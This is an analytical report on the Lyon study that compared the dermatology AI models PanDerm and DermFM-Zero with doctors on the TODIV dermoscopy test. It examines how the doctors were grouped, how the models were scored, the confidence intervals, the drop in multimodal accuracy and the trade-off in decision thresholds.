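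How to interpret PanDerm's 72.2% depends on whether the team fitted the model on TODIV cases. If they fitted it on some cases and tested it on the rest, the model would have learned features specific to this collection, such as its cameras, its mix of lesions and how its makers used the "other" categories. Its score would then be weak evidence of how it would perform in another hospital. If PanDerm had not been fitted on any TODIV cases, the test was harder and the score is more impressive. The second possibility is more likely, but only a description of the fitting could settle the question.

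### PanDerm's results before the Lyon study

Yan and colleagues tested PanDerm on 28 benchmarks, which are standard sets of images with known answers. Besides diagnosis, the tasks included counting moles, outlining lesions, detecting changes between two visits and predicting which melanomas would spread. PanDerm beat the other AI models on nearly all the benchmarks. On ten public collections for diagnosing pigmented lesions, its average lead over the next-best model was 5.1% for dermoscopic images and 8.0% for clinical photographs. It often matched the other models with 10% to 30% of the labelled images they needed.

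These benchmarks compare PanDerm with other AI models, not with doctors. Many also test a model on images from the same collection that supplied its labelled examples. For example, HAM10000, a dermoscopic collection, was split into 60% for training, 20% for choosing the best version of the model and 20% for the final test. The developers did test melanoma diagnosis on images from seven outside centres, and PanDerm again beat the other models on all of them.

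PanDerm's most striking result against doctors came from a study of early melanoma. The study used 179 lesions from a private dermatology clinic that had photographed most of them repeatedly through a dermatoscope before removing them. Pathologists had found 89 melanomas and 90 benign lesions. Most of the melanomas had not yet grown below the top layer of skin, and the 34 that had were only 0.5 mm thick on average. Seven dermatologists and five trainees viewed each lesion's images in order, starting with the first alone, and judged whether the lesion was benign or malignant. PanDerm flagged 69 of the 89 melanomas at the first image, while the human reviewers caught 29. Its overall accuracy was also 3.6% higher than the best reviewer's.

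The number of melanomas flagged at the first image means little without the number of false alarms, because a system that called every lesion malignant would have flagged all 89. PanDerm's higher overall accuracy shows that it was not simply flagging lesions indiscriminately. The comparison still favoured it in other ways. The researchers had fine-tuned PanDerm on lesions from the same clinic, using ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the collection into ten parts and judged each part with a model trained on the others. PanDerm never trained on the lesion it was judging, but it did learn from images taken with the same cameras and from a collection in which half the lesions were melanomas. The reviewers had not practised on this collection. They could also expect further images of most lesions, which gave them a reason to wait before calling a subtle one malignant, as a doctor might in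 a clinic.

The Lyon test removed most of these advantages. It required one of nine diagnoses instead of a yes or no, included rare tumours and, judging by the researchers' explanations, came from a source that PanDerm had not trained on. A comparison with an earlier test shows the effect of this added difficulty. On the seven categories of the 2018 ISIC test, a fine-tuned PanDerm had correctly identified 80.4% of lesions, averaged over the categories, including 87.2% of melanomas. In Lyon its best score was 72.2%. The two figures use different averages and different numbers of categories, so the drop is only approximate.

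Earlier networks had lost far more accuracy on unfamiliar images. In *Generalizability and usefulness of artificial intelligence*, researchers trained CNNs on the 2019 ISIC training images and tested them on a new collection. The CNNs were significantly less accurate there on moles, melanomas and actinic keratoses, and they misclassified 31.1% of the melanomas, thick and thin alike. When the researchers used the CNNs to pick out suspicious lesions, sensitivity was 99.7% but specificity was only 8.2%. The CNNs marked 92.7% of all lesions as suspicious, which would save a clinic almost no work.

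Even small changes to an image can alter a CNN's answer. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports that simple transformations of lesion images, such as rotation, led CNNs with dermatologist-level scores to give wrong answers on 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the image collection. Rotating an image doesn't change the correct diagnosis, so these CNNs had partly relied on details unrelated to it.

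PanDerm's broader training should make it more reliable in new settings, and its results from the seven outside centres support that. But the tests there covered only whether a lesion was a melanoma, and they compared PanDerm with the other AI models. A model can outperform the others at every centre and still lose accuracy in a new setting if the others lose more.

### Newer dermatology models

PanDerm appeared in 2025, and researchers soon began comparing new models with it. *DermINO* (2025) introduces a foundation model that combines self-supervised and supervised training, and compares it with PanDerm and other models. *Derm1M* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents DermLIP, a family of models trained on images paired with text. DermLIP outperformed earlier foundation models on eight datasets. The team behind it overlaps with PanDerm's and includes Tschandl and Kittler.

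Some newer systems have beaten PanDerm in direct comparisons. In *SkinGPT-X* (2026), several AI agents work together on a diagnosis. In its developers' tests, the system was more accurate on all four image collections than versions of PanDerm they had fine-tuned separately for each. Its accuracy ranged from 86.6% on HAM10000 to 35.8% on DDI31, a harder collection with more varied skin tones, so a lead on such benchmarks is weak evidence of how often a system will be right elsewhere. In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026), a combination of several models beat PanDerm at tasks other than diagnosis that involved working out details about the patient from an image. It scored 0.74 to PanDerm's 0.51 on the patient's age, but the two were almost level on whether a lesion had grown.

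The most relevant newer model is DermFM-Zero, PanDerm's successor, which Yan, Li and colleagues tested on TODIV. Its training began like PanDerm's, with hidden patches and a CLIP teacher, but used more than 3 million images. A second stage used about a million images paired with text and trained the model to place each image's features close to those of its own text and far from those of other texts. As a result, DermFM-Zero can diagnose without a classification head. It converts a phrase for each possible diagnosis, such as "a photo of melanoma", into features and picks the diagnosis whose features are closest to the image's.

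DermFM-Zero can make zero-shot diagnoses, meaning that it needs no labelled examples prepared for the particular test. A clinic could therefore use it for a new set of diagnoses without collecting images and fitting the model again. The model had still learned from many diagnoses during training. More than half of its paired training images came from skin clinics in Australia and New Zealand, with labels covering 65 kinds of skin disease.

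DermFM-Zero scored 71.7% on TODIV using both clinical and dermoscopic images. This was well above multimodal PanDerm (66.3%), which also used clinical photographs, but half a point below image-only PanDerm. DermFM-Zero beat the board-certified dermatologists' average of 69.4% and trailed clinicians with more than ten years' experience by 1.9 points, almost the same margin as PanDerm in the Lyon study. The clinicians' answers were probably much the same in both studies. Yan, Li and colleagues report 1,090 clinicians, but this may be a count of tests instead of people, because it is so close to the Lyon study's 1,092 tests.

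On other collections, DermFM-Zero beat second-placed PanDerm by an average of 9.6% when the researchers gave each model only a tenth of the usual labelled images for linear probing. PanDerm is therefore no longer the strongest dermatology model on general benchmarks, though its image-only score on TODIV is still competitive with its successor's. The researchers tested DermFM-Zero on TODIV only zero-shot, and a version fitted to the nine categories might do better. It would need to gain about two points to match the most experienced doctors.

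## Grouping the doctors and scoring nine diagnoses

The doctors in the Lyon study were mostly early in their careers. According to *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, their median age was 33, and the middle half were between 29 and 37. Most were French, and 559 of the 652 (85.7%) were women. They took 1,092 tests of 100 cases each, for a total of 109,200 diagnoses, or about 98 for each case in the pool.

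Few of the participants can have had more than ten years' experience with dermoscopy. Only about a quarter were 37 or older, the age at which a doctor who started at 27 would reach ten years.

Many were probably beginners in dermoscopy. Anriot and colleagues describe 67 general practitioners who took TODIV between March 2023 and January 2024, almost entirely within the period of the Lyon study. Of these, 48 had used dermoscopy for less than a year, and none had used it for more than ten years.

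Others may have been Thomas's own students. He told HMP Global Learning Network that many students of dermatology and general medicine take the test. He also runs a dermoscopy diploma. According to Université Claude Bernard Lyon 1's *Descriptif du Parcours* (2022), the course admitted 50 dermatologists and dermatology trainees a year, gave them practice cases five days a week for 30 weeks, and tested them before, during and after the course. At that time, before the Lyon study, it used its own 40-question tests. If later classes took TODIV at the same points, that would help explain why 652 doctors completed 1,092 tests. It would also mean that some of the doctors had learned dermoscopy from the people who wrote the test.

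### Accuracy by years of dermoscopy

The team grouped the doctors by how long they had used dermoscopy. The standard deviations in the table measure how much scores varied around each average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average. Someone picking among the nine categories at random would score about 11%.

| Doctors or AI system | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
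|---|---|---|
| Doctors, under 1 year | 59.1% | – |
| Doctors, 1 to 3 years | 68.2% | 7.6 points |
| Doctors, 3 to 10 years | close to 72% | – |
| Doctors, over 10 years | 74.2% | 5.7 points |
| All doctors | 65.9% | 10.5 points |
| CNN | 56.7% | 3.9 points |
| PanDerm, image-only | 72.2% | 3.5 points |
| PanDerm, multimodal | 66.3% | 3.8 points |

The abstract gives 68.2% as the score of doctors with less than three years' experience, and news reports repeated that label, including HMP Global Learning Network's *Foundation AI Model Surpasses Early-Career Dermatologists but Falls Short of Experts* and Smith's (2026) *Experienced Physicians Outperform AI Model in Skin Lesion Diagnoses*. The figure cannot cover everyone with less than three years' experience. If all these doctors had averaged 68.2%, and the more experienced doctors had scored higher, the average for all doctors would have been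 above 68.2%. It was 65.9%, because those with less than a year of dermoscopy averaged only 59.1%. The 68.2% must therefore be the score of doctors with one to three years' experience, one of the bands Anriot and colleagues used for the general practitioners.

The study's conclusion about less experienced doctors still holds, since image-only PanDerm beat the one-to-three-year group by 4.0 points and the beginners by 13.1. But its lead over all doctors with less than three years' experience is larger than the often-quoted 4.0 points.

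For the three-to-ten-year group, the abstract reports only that PanDerm matched it. McNulty describes this as a statistical match, meaning the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The "close to 72%" in the table is an estimate based on that match.

Thomas went further in his talk, saying that every human being had outperformed the CNN and that all the well-trained experts had done better than the most advanced AI. That is true of the averages but almost certainly not of every doctor. The average was 65.9% with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so roughly one test in five would fall below the CNN's 56.7%. The 44 general practitioners who answered a follow-up survey had a mean diagnosis grade of 52, and the 23 who did not had a mean of 38. If the grade is the percentage of correct diagnoses, the 67 together averaged about 47%, which is also well below the CNN.

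The study compared different people at different stages, so the rise from 59.1% to 74.2% does not measure how much one doctor improves in ten years. The beginners probably included many general practitioners, while the most experienced group was probably mostly dermatologists, so specialist training may explain part of the difference. Doctors who find dermoscopy difficult may also give it up before they reach ten years. Testing the same doctors over several years would separate these effects.

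The average for all doctors also depends on who took part. If each of the four groups had supplied a quarter of the tests, the average would have been about 68.4% rather than 65.9%, and multimodal PanDerm would have trailed the doctors by two points instead of leading them by less than one. Comparing the model with a single experience group is more informative, because the result does not depend on how many beginners took part.

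### What makes a doctor an expert

The Lyon team classed doctors with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience as experts. Years are easy to record, but they are a poor measure of how much a doctor has practised. A doctor who had used a dermatoscope once a week for eleven years would count as an expert, but one who had examined forty lesions a day for four years would not.

The alternative is to test each doctor's skill directly, which requires a good test. Ternov, Vestergaard and colleagues (2021) knew of no validated one when they began developing their own, described in *Reliable test of clinicians’ mastery in skin cancer diagnostics*. Müller and colleagues, whose study in Vienna compared dermoscopic images with clinical close-ups, also sorted their readers by skill. Each reader first diagnosed 30 cases separate from the main test, scoring a point for each correct answer, and the researchers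 used the scores to form groups of low (117 readers), medium (72) and high expertise (94). If researchers instead picked the experts by their scores on the main test, the experts would be bound to do well on it, partly because the group would include people who were merely lucky.

Thirty cases give only a rough measure of skill. A reader whose long-run accuracy is 65% can expect about 19 or 20 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so two equally skilled readers could easily be placed in different groups.

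Years of dermoscopy separated the Lyon doctors at least as well as the short test separated the Vienna readers. Müller and colleagues found that the odds of a correct answer were 1.54 times as high in the high-expertise group as in the low-expertise group. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In Lyon, the odds were 2.88 for the most experienced doctors (74.2 divided by 25.8) and 1.44 for the beginners (59.1 divided by 40.9), a ratio of about 2. The two studies used different cases and different kinds of readers, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. Still, years of dermoscopy seem to be a reasonable way to sort doctors into groups, even if they are a poor guide to any one doctor's accuracy.

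Both studies also relied largely on people who chose to take part. The Vienna readers were volunteers playing an online quiz, and TODIV is a self-assessment tool. A dermatologist who takes a 100-case dermoscopy test after ten years in practice may well be keener on dermoscopy than most colleagues of the same age. If so, the Lyon experts' 74.2% is higher than the average for all French dermatologists with ten years' experience.

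Repeat tests may have raised the doctors' scores further. A second TODIV test shares on average only about nine of its 100 cases with the first, so remembering the answers would help little. Practice could help more, since the Vienna readers became more likely to answer correctly as they worked through more cases. Low scorers may also have been less willing to take TODIV again, as the general practitioners who ignored the follow-up survey were mostly those with lower scores. The repeat tests would then have come disproportionately from better doctors.

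Researchers can deal with this by counting only each doctor's first test, or by using a statistical model that recognises which answers came from the same person. Müller and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, which in simplified form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = group effect + reader effect + image effect

where p is the chance of a correct answer. The reader effect allows one person to be consistently better or worse than others in the same group, so ten rounds by one enthusiast do not count as evidence from ten people. The image effect does the same for lesions that are unusually easy or hard. Applied to the Lyon answers, such a model could estimate how experts in general would compare with PanDerm on lesions in general.

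### How the team scored the AI systems

A doctor has time for only one or a few tests, while an AI system can diagnose the whole pool in minutes. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the team evaluated the AI systems on all 1,117 cases. Thomas said in his talk that each system took 100,000 tests. The two accounts are consistent if the team recorded each system's answer to every case, then drew 100,000 tests of 100 cases from the pool and scored the system on each.

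This procedure puts the AI scores in the same form as the doctors' scores, with an average and a spread for tests of 100 cases. It adds no new information about the AI, because a trained network normally gives the same answer each time it processes the same image. Over 100,000 tests, PanDerm's single answer to a typical case would have counted about 9,000 times.

PanDerm's standard deviation of 3.5 points therefore reflects only the luck of the draw, meaning whether a test happened to contain easier or harder cases. A calculation supports this. If a system is right on a share p of all cases, its score on randomly drawn tests of n cases has a standard deviation of about

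√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.722 and n = 100, the formula gives 4.5 points, or 4.3 after adjusting for the fact that no case appears twice in a test. The reported figure is somewhat lower, as expected, because the team kept a mix of case types in each test, which makes the tests more alike. The same formula gives 4.7 points for the CNN and 4.5 for multimodal PanDerm, and their reported figures are lower by almost the same proportion.

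The doctors' scores vary with the draw of cases too, and also because some doctors are better than others. The experts' standard deviation was 5.7 points. Variances (squared standard deviations) add up when the causes are independent, so if the draw of cases contributed about 3.5 points, as it did for PanDerm, the remainder is √(5.7² − 3.5²), or 4.5 points. This is a rough estimate of how much the experts differed from one another, including any day-to-day variation in their performance.

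The team weighted every case equally when calculating accuracy. Weighting each category equally, as the ISIC organisers did in 2019, would have favoured whoever was better at the rare diagnoses. The reported averages are not enough to tell whether this would have widened or reversed the experts' lead.

### What the confidence intervals cover

Researchers usually report a difference with a 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The abstract gives two of these intervals, and one contains a misprint. The abstract lists the doctors' lead over the CNN as 9.2 points, with an interval from −9.8 to 8.5, but an interval has to contain the difference it describes. This one also includes zero, which contradicts the P value of less than 0.001 printed beside it.

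The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign. The range from −9.8 to −8.5 is centred on about −9.2, which is the CNN's score minus the doctors' score. If the CNN's score were subtracted from the doctors' score instead, the range would be 8.5 to 9.8.

The usual formula gives nearly the same answer. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. For the doctors' 1,092 tests, this is 10.5 / √1,092, or 0.32 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from 8.6 to 9.8. Counting the 652 doctors instead would give 8.4 to 10.0, which is a worse match. The team therefore seems to have counted every test as a separate observation, even when the same doctor took several, and to have treated the CNN's average as almost exact.

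The abstract doesn't give the size of each group, but the other interval allows a rough estimate if the team used the same method throughout. PanDerm's lead of 4.0 points over the one-to-three-year group had an interval from 3.2 to 4.9. With a standard deviation of 7.6 points, an interval that narrow requires about 300 tests. If the two more experienced groups together averaged about 73%, the beginners must have taken about 450 tests to bring the overall average down to 65.9%. That leaves about 330 tests for everyone with more than three years' experience. These estimates use rounded figures, and each could be off by several dozen tests.

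The average for the three-to-ten-year group is missing. If that group took 200 of the 330 tests, its average had to be within about one point of PanDerm's 72.2% for the difference to be statistically insignificant.

The narrow intervals describe how precisely the study measured the doctors on this pool of cases, but allow for little or no uncertainty about how either side would do on other lesions. This also affects the P values. A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference. For a given difference, it shrinks as the number of observations grows, and a computer can draw any number of tests.

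If two AI systems gave the right answer on the same cases in the pool except for one, their accuracy would differ by 1/1,117, or 0.09 percentage points. After 100,000 drawn tests each, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.016 points. Treating the draws as independent evidence would then give a P value far below 0.001, although the only evidence for a difference would be a single lesion.

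The Lyon team's comparisons with doctors are less extreme because the doctors took a limited number of tests. But when the team treats PanDerm's score as exact, as few as 32 tests by experts would make a two-point gap statistically significant. The ASCO Post reports that PanDerm was "significantly less accurate" than the most experienced doctors. This finding is good evidence that experts do better on the TODIV cases, but much weaker evidence that they would do better on a new collection of cases.

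### How much a two-point lead means

The following estimates are calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, not taken from the paper. An average expert correctly diagnosed two more cases in every 100 than image-only PanDerm did, which would be about 22 more across the whole pool of 1,117.

On a single test, luck can easily outweigh a lead that small. If an expert and PanDerm each took a separate, randomly drawn test, the expert's lead would average 2.0 points, with a standard deviation of √(5.7² + 3.5²), or 6.7 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the expert would score higher about 62% of the time. By the same method, PanDerm would beat a doctor with one to three years' experience about 68% of the time. If the expert and PanDerm took the same test, an easy or hard draw would affect both, and the expert's chances would probably be slightly better.

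More tests would reduce the role of luck but not the differences between experts. If the experts' underlying accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, about a third of them would do worse than PanDerm even over very many TODIV cases, and the best tenth would score about 80% or more. For a patient, the choice of expert could therefore matter more than the average difference between experts and PanDerm.

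The result could also change with a different set of equally difficult lesions. PanDerm was right on 72.2% of 1,117 cases. If these are a random sample of the lesions such a test might include, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.722 × 0.278 / 1,117), or about 2.6 points. PanDerm's accuracy on such lesions in general could then be between about 69.6% and 74.8%, a range that includes the experts' average.

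This margin applies to PanDerm's score, not directly to the gap between PanDerm and the experts. A new, harder collection would probably lower the experts' score too, so the gap could vary less than either score alone. How much less depends on whether the experts and PanDerm tend to miss the same lesions. If they mostly miss different ones, the margin around the gap would be about as wide as the gap itself.

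DermFM-Zero's similar deficit does not settle the matter, because it was measured on the same cases. An independent check would need many new lesions. Reducing the margin of error on PanDerm's score from 2.6 points to 1 point would take about 7,700 cases, nearly seven times as many as TODIV has.

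## Adding clinical photographs and patient details

Adding clinical photographs and patient details cut PanDerm's accuracy from 72.2% to 66.3%, a loss of about 66 correct answers across the pool. According to McNulty, this surprised the researchers, who had expected the extra information to help. The 5.9-point drop is too large to be explained by which cases happened to be in the pool. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 3.8 points if the two versions' errors were unrelated, and smaller if they tended to miss the same lesions.

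The multimodal version received the photographs and the patient details together, so the two scores cannot show which of them lowered its accuracy.

### How an extra input can spoil a correct answer

A model that receives several inputs has to merge them. The simplest way is to calculate a set of probabilities from each input and average them. Another is to join the features from all the inputs into one list and use a single classification head to weigh them.

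The Google model that Rikhye and colleagues studied combines images and patient details earlier. It converts the answers to 25 questions about the patient into two sets of numbers, multiplies the image's features by the first set, then adds the second. A patient's age or symptoms can therefore strengthen some image features and weaken others.

News reports of the Lyon study don't specify which method multimodal PanDerm used, but a poor input can cause trouble with any of them. Suppose a melanoma looks suspicious through a dermatoscope but looks like an ordinary mole in a photograph taken from further away (the probabilities are invented):

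| | Melanoma | Mole | Seborrhoeic keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic image | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Clinical photograph | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Equal average | 32.5% | 50% | 17.5% |
| Average with 80% of the weight on dermoscopy | 43% | 38% | 19% |

The model correctly ranks melanoma first from the dermoscopic image alone, but the equal average gives the wrong answer. To keep melanoma first, the model would have to give dermoscopy at least 73% of the weight.

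A model usually learns such weights during training. If its training photographs were sharp and informative, it learns to give photographs a lot of weight. It then gives worse photographs the same weight, because it was not trained to lower the weight for poor ones.

Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *JI-ADF*, let the weights vary from lesion to lesion. Their model produces one set of probabilities from the images, one from the patient details and one from both together, and a small extra network sets how much each contributes to the final answer. This could protect against a bad photograph, but only if the extra network can detect one, which it may not learn to do from a collection that contains few.

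### Whether the photographs were too distant

The Lyon researchers suspect a distribution shift, because TODIV's photographs were taken from farther away than the close-ups PanDerm was trained on. Distance could also remove information. PanDerm works on images of 224 by 224 pixels, according to Yan and colleagues, so larger photographs have to be shrunk or cropped first. A lesion that fills half the width of a close-up is 112 pixels across after shrinking. In a photograph of a whole forearm, the same lesion might fill a twentieth of the width and be about 11 pixels across, which would make its border and colours almost impossible to make out.

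The researchers' explanation fits poorly with one detail of PanDerm's self-supervised training. Yan and colleagues describe the clinical photographs used in that training as "wide-field" images of the lesion and the surrounding skin, so the model was probably trained on more than close-ups. The mismatch may have arisen later, if the labelled photographs that the Lyon team used to fit the model were mostly close-ups.

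PanDerm's successor, DermFM-Zero, did much better on the same cases with both kinds of image. A model given the TODIV photographs can therefore score well above 66.3%, but this result doesn't show whether the photographs improved DermFM-Zero's performance or just reduced it less than PanDerm's.

The patient details may also have contributed to the drop. They can help when a model's training and test cases are alike. In *Interpretable multimodal fusion for skin lesion classification using dermoscopic images*, adding age, sex and lesion location raised a model's accuracy from 90.3% to 95.0%, and adding location alone raised it to 93.5%. But the benefit may not carry over to a new collection. In *Multimodal deep learning ensemble framework for skin cancer detection*, patient details slightly improved a model for the 2019 ISIC data in cross-validation, but helped less on the official test. TODIV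 deliberately includes atypical cases, so what a model has learned about the usual patient or body site could be even less reliable there.

In another study, a model's accuracy dropped to 76.2% when it used both clinical and dermoscopic images. This was one of only two studies that gave a model both types of image, out of 22 reviewed in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence for Skin Cancer Detection in Asia* (Ang and Oh, 2025).

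Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite on MILK10k, a public collection of 5,240 lesions, each with a close-up and a dermoscopic image. Its separate test images come from the same sources as its training images, according to *MILK10k* (2025), so the photographs should match. The researchers trained versions of their model on every combination of inputs. The percentages below show how many lesions of each diagnosis the model recognised, averaged over the diagnoses:

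| Inputs | Lesions recognised |
|---|---|
| Patient details only | 36.7% |
| Close-up only | 39.1% |
| Dermoscopic image only | 41.6% |
| Close-up and patient details | 38.9% |
| Dermoscopic image and patient details | 45.1% |
| Dermoscopic image and close-up | 46.4% |
| All three | 53.6% |

The model scored 12 points higher with the full set of inputs than with dermoscopy alone. This supports the Lyon researchers' explanation, since photographs helped when they resembled the ones in training. The support is indirect because the model and the lesions were different. ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark* also has only 479 test lesions across eleven diagnoses, so the small differences in the table could be due to chance.

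A few experiments on the TODIV cases could test the explanation directly:

| Change to multimodal PanDerm | What a clear rise in accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|
| Remove the photographs, keep the patient details | The photographs were lowering its accuracy |
| Remove the patient details, keep the photographs | The patient details were lowering its accuracy |
| Crop each photograph around the lesion | Distance or a cluttered background was the problem |
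| Refit the model on distant photographs | The model had given unfamiliar photographs too much weight |

Refitting could teach PanDerm to give distant photographs less weight, but it could not restore detail lost when the photographs were shrunk. Cropping them before shrinking could preserve that detail if the originals were sharp enough. If the team refitted the model on some of the TODIV cases, it would also have to refit the image-only version on the same cases, so that both learned the collection's mix of lesions. As of early December 2026, no published follow-up appears to have run any of these experiments on TODIV.

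### When the conditions change as well as the photographs

Distribution shift can involve much more than camera distance. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* notes that dermatology collections can differ in diagnoses, patients and imaging methods all at once. To separate some of these effects, the researchers deliberately skewed one collection by sex, skin tone and age.

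Rikhye and colleagues tested Google's model on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. They counted an answer as correct if the model's top three diagnoses included the one that a panel of dermatologists thought most likely. By this measure, the model was right on 74% of the cases that clinicians had photographed and 71% of those that patients had photographed.

The researchers then resampled the cases so that the mix of conditions matched the model's training data. Accuracy rose to 84% for clinicians' photographs and 79% for patients'. The model's errors were linked to certain categories of condition, but not to demographic factors. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from the conditions shown in the photographs rather than who had taken them.

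Fixing the problem also took relatively little retraining. With additional training examples, retraining only the model's last layer raised accuracy to 86% and 84% on the original mix of conditions. Retraining the whole model did no better, at 85% and 83%. Most of the cases were rashes, infections and other non-tumour conditions, so the same fix might work less well for skin cancer.

An unfamiliar mix of conditions doesn't easily explain PanDerm's drop, because both versions diagnosed the same lesions. The mix could still have hurt the multimodal version more if the patient details pushed it towards diagnoses that were common in its training data. Removing those details would test this too.

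### Missed cancers on the palms, soles and nails

The multimodal and image-only versions both missed the acral cancers, so these misses do not explain why the multimodal version did worse. They point to a separate weakness, possibly caused by the suspected shortage of acral melanomas in public training collections.

Image collections from mostly white populations are likely to have too few acral melanomas. Ang and Oh report that the main acral type makes up about half of all melanomas in Asia but only 2% to 3% in Caucasian populations. Pigment along the fine parallel ridges of the palms and soles suggests melanoma. HealthDay's *Dermoscopic Patterns Identified for Acral Lentiginous Melanoma* (2026) describes a review of 41 studies that found this pattern in 79.6% of acral melanomas and 0.6% of acral moles. A model cannot learn the pattern from melanomas on the back or legs, where the skin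 has no such ridges.

Shah, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *4320 Acral, Head and Neck Melanoma Subtype Classification Performance*, tested the effect of such a shortage. They trained a CNN on 10,008 public dermoscopic images, only ten of which showed acral melanomas. Its AUC was 0.763 on 362 acral lesions and 0.805 on 317 non-acral ones, a gap that could easily be chance with samples of that size. The researchers then increased the representation of acral training images tenfold, and the acral AUC hardly changed, at 0.756.

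Shah and colleagues concluded that special collections for each type of melanoma might be unnecessary, because a network can learn the relevant features from other lesions. Their experiment supports this only weakly, since it repeated the same ten melanomas many times and so cannot show what a network would learn from hundreds of different ones. In *Acral melanoma detection using a convolutional neural network for dermoscopy images*, a CNN trained on acral images was more than 80% accurate, close to an expert's accuracy. The two studies used different lesions and measures, so comparing them doesn't show how much training on acral images helped.

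PanDerm's earlier tests could have hidden this weakness. Yan and colleagues found that it performed consistently across body sites, but acknowledged that they had mainly measured overall accuracy and that the range of diseases varied by site. A model could have high overall accuracy on foot lesions and still miss most of the melanomas among them.

To confirm that PanDerm is worse at acral cancers, the Lyon team would need to compare its miss rates for cancers on the hands and feet and for those elsewhere. If TODIV contains many acral cancers, they could make up most of the missed lesions even if PanDerm recognised them as often as other cancers. More training images might help, but Thomas told HMP Global Learning Network that gathering images with known diagnoses would be very expensive.

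### What doctors gain from a second image

The Lyon researchers contrast PanDerm with "human readers who benefit from clinical context". Their study could not measure that benefit, because every case came with clinical photographs and patient details. To measure it, they would have needed some doctors to diagnose from dermoscopic images alone.

In a similar comparison in Vienna, Müller and colleagues let readers change their answer after seeing the second image of each lesion. Adding a dermoscopic image to a close-up raised accuracy by 5.7%, while adding a close-up to a dermoscopic image raised it by 2.6%.

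Extra images sometimes led people to change right answers to wrong ones as well. The study's odds ratios appear to compare how many answers readers corrected with how many they spoiled in this way. After seeing the close-up, readers corrected about 140 answers for every 100 they spoiled. If the 2.6% gain is in percentage points, they corrected roughly 9% of all answers and spoiled about 6.5%.

The balance depended heavily on the lesion:

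| Lesion | Corrected per 100 spoiled, close-up added | Corrected per 100 spoiled, dermoscopy added |
|---|---|---|
| Mole | 229 | 63 |
| Melanoma | 117 | 354 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 121 | 235 |
| Vascular lesion | 35 | 500 |

The close-up mainly helped readers recognise moles. For melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, its small benefit could have been due to chance, and for vascular lesions it did more harm than good. Dermoscopy greatly improved the diagnosis of both cancers but made readers worse at recognising moles. Müller and colleagues suggest that less experienced readers mistook subtle features of moles for signs of melanoma.

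The close-up brought no statistically significant improvement for readers with high expertise. They corrected about 121 answers for every 100 they changed from right to wrong (95% confidence interval 94 to 154). That interval is compatible with a real benefit, and it overlaps with the interval for the medium-expertise group, who corrected 163 per 100. The study therefore shows that close-ups help readers with less expertise, but it does not show that experts benefit less.

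These results only partly support the contrast between doctors and PanDerm. The Vienna readers saw close-ups, which are probably easier to use than TODIV's distant photographs, and their study did not test the effect of patient details. The evidence is also weakest for experts, the only group in Lyon that clearly beat image-only PanDerm. They may have done better because they used the context better or because they read the dermoscopic images better. Asking experts to diagnose TODIV cases with and without the photographs and patient details would show how much each skill contributed.

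## Telling benign from malignant lesions

When the question was only whether a lesion was benign or malignant, image-only PanDerm beat the average doctor by a wide margin. The ASCO Post gives the main figures:

| | Image-only PanDerm | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Specificity | 94% | 65% |
| AUC (95% confidence interval) | 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) | 0.78 (0.76 to 0.81) |

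The doctors' AUC is for their consensus on each lesion, not their individual answers. Multimodal PanDerm had an even higher specificity of 97%, according to McNulty. The most experienced doctors had the highest sensitivity, but news reports of the study don't include the figure.

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It weights the two equally however many of the lesions are benign, so someone who calls every lesion benign gets 0.50, the score expected from random guessing.

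The definition also makes it possible to work out PanDerm's sensitivity, which the news reports omit as well:

sensitivity = 2 × balanced accuracy − specificity

The image-only version's sensitivity is 2 × 0.82 − 0.94, or 0.70, so PanDerm classified about three in ten malignant lesions as benign. Rounding in the published figures could change this by a percentage point or two. The multimodal version probably missed slightly more, because its balanced accuracy was at most 0.82, which means its sensitivity was at most 0.67.

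### How the threshold trades one error for another

A model like PanDerm can score how suspicious each lesion is, for example by adding the probabilities of the malignant categories. Users then choose a threshold and treat every lesion that scores above it as malignant. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, even though the model's scores don't change.

AUC measures the quality of the scores without requiring a threshold. PanDerm's AUC of 0.91 means that, in pairs of one malignant and one benign lesion, it ranks the malignant lesion higher 91% of the time.

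Doctors who answer only "benign" or "malignant" don't give lesions a score, so a single doctor's AUC equals their balanced accuracy. The doctors' consensus reached 0.78, while their average balanced accuracy was 0.65, perhaps because individual mistakes partly cancel out when many people judge the same lesion. The consensus appears to include beginners as well as experts, so the comparison doesn't show that PanDerm ranked lesions better than the experts did.

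The table below gives rough estimates of PanDerm's errors at other thresholds, based on the Lyon figures and assuming that its scores for benign and malignant lesions each follow a bell curve. The curves are fitted to an AUC of 0.91, a specificity of 94% and a sensitivity of 70%. The last two columns apply the estimates to 1,000 lesions, 100 of them malignant.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | False alarms |
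|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the Lyon study | 70% | 94% | 30 | 54 |
| Lower | 80% | 87% | 20 | 117 |
| Lower still | 90% | 70% | 10 | 270 |
| Very low | 95% | 51% | 5 | 441 |

Each extra cancer found brings more false alarms than the one before. Going from 70 to 80 cancers found adds about six false alarms per extra cancer, while going from 90 to 95 adds about 34. Balanced accuracy also depends partly on the choice of threshold, falling from 0.82 in the first row to 0.73 in the last.

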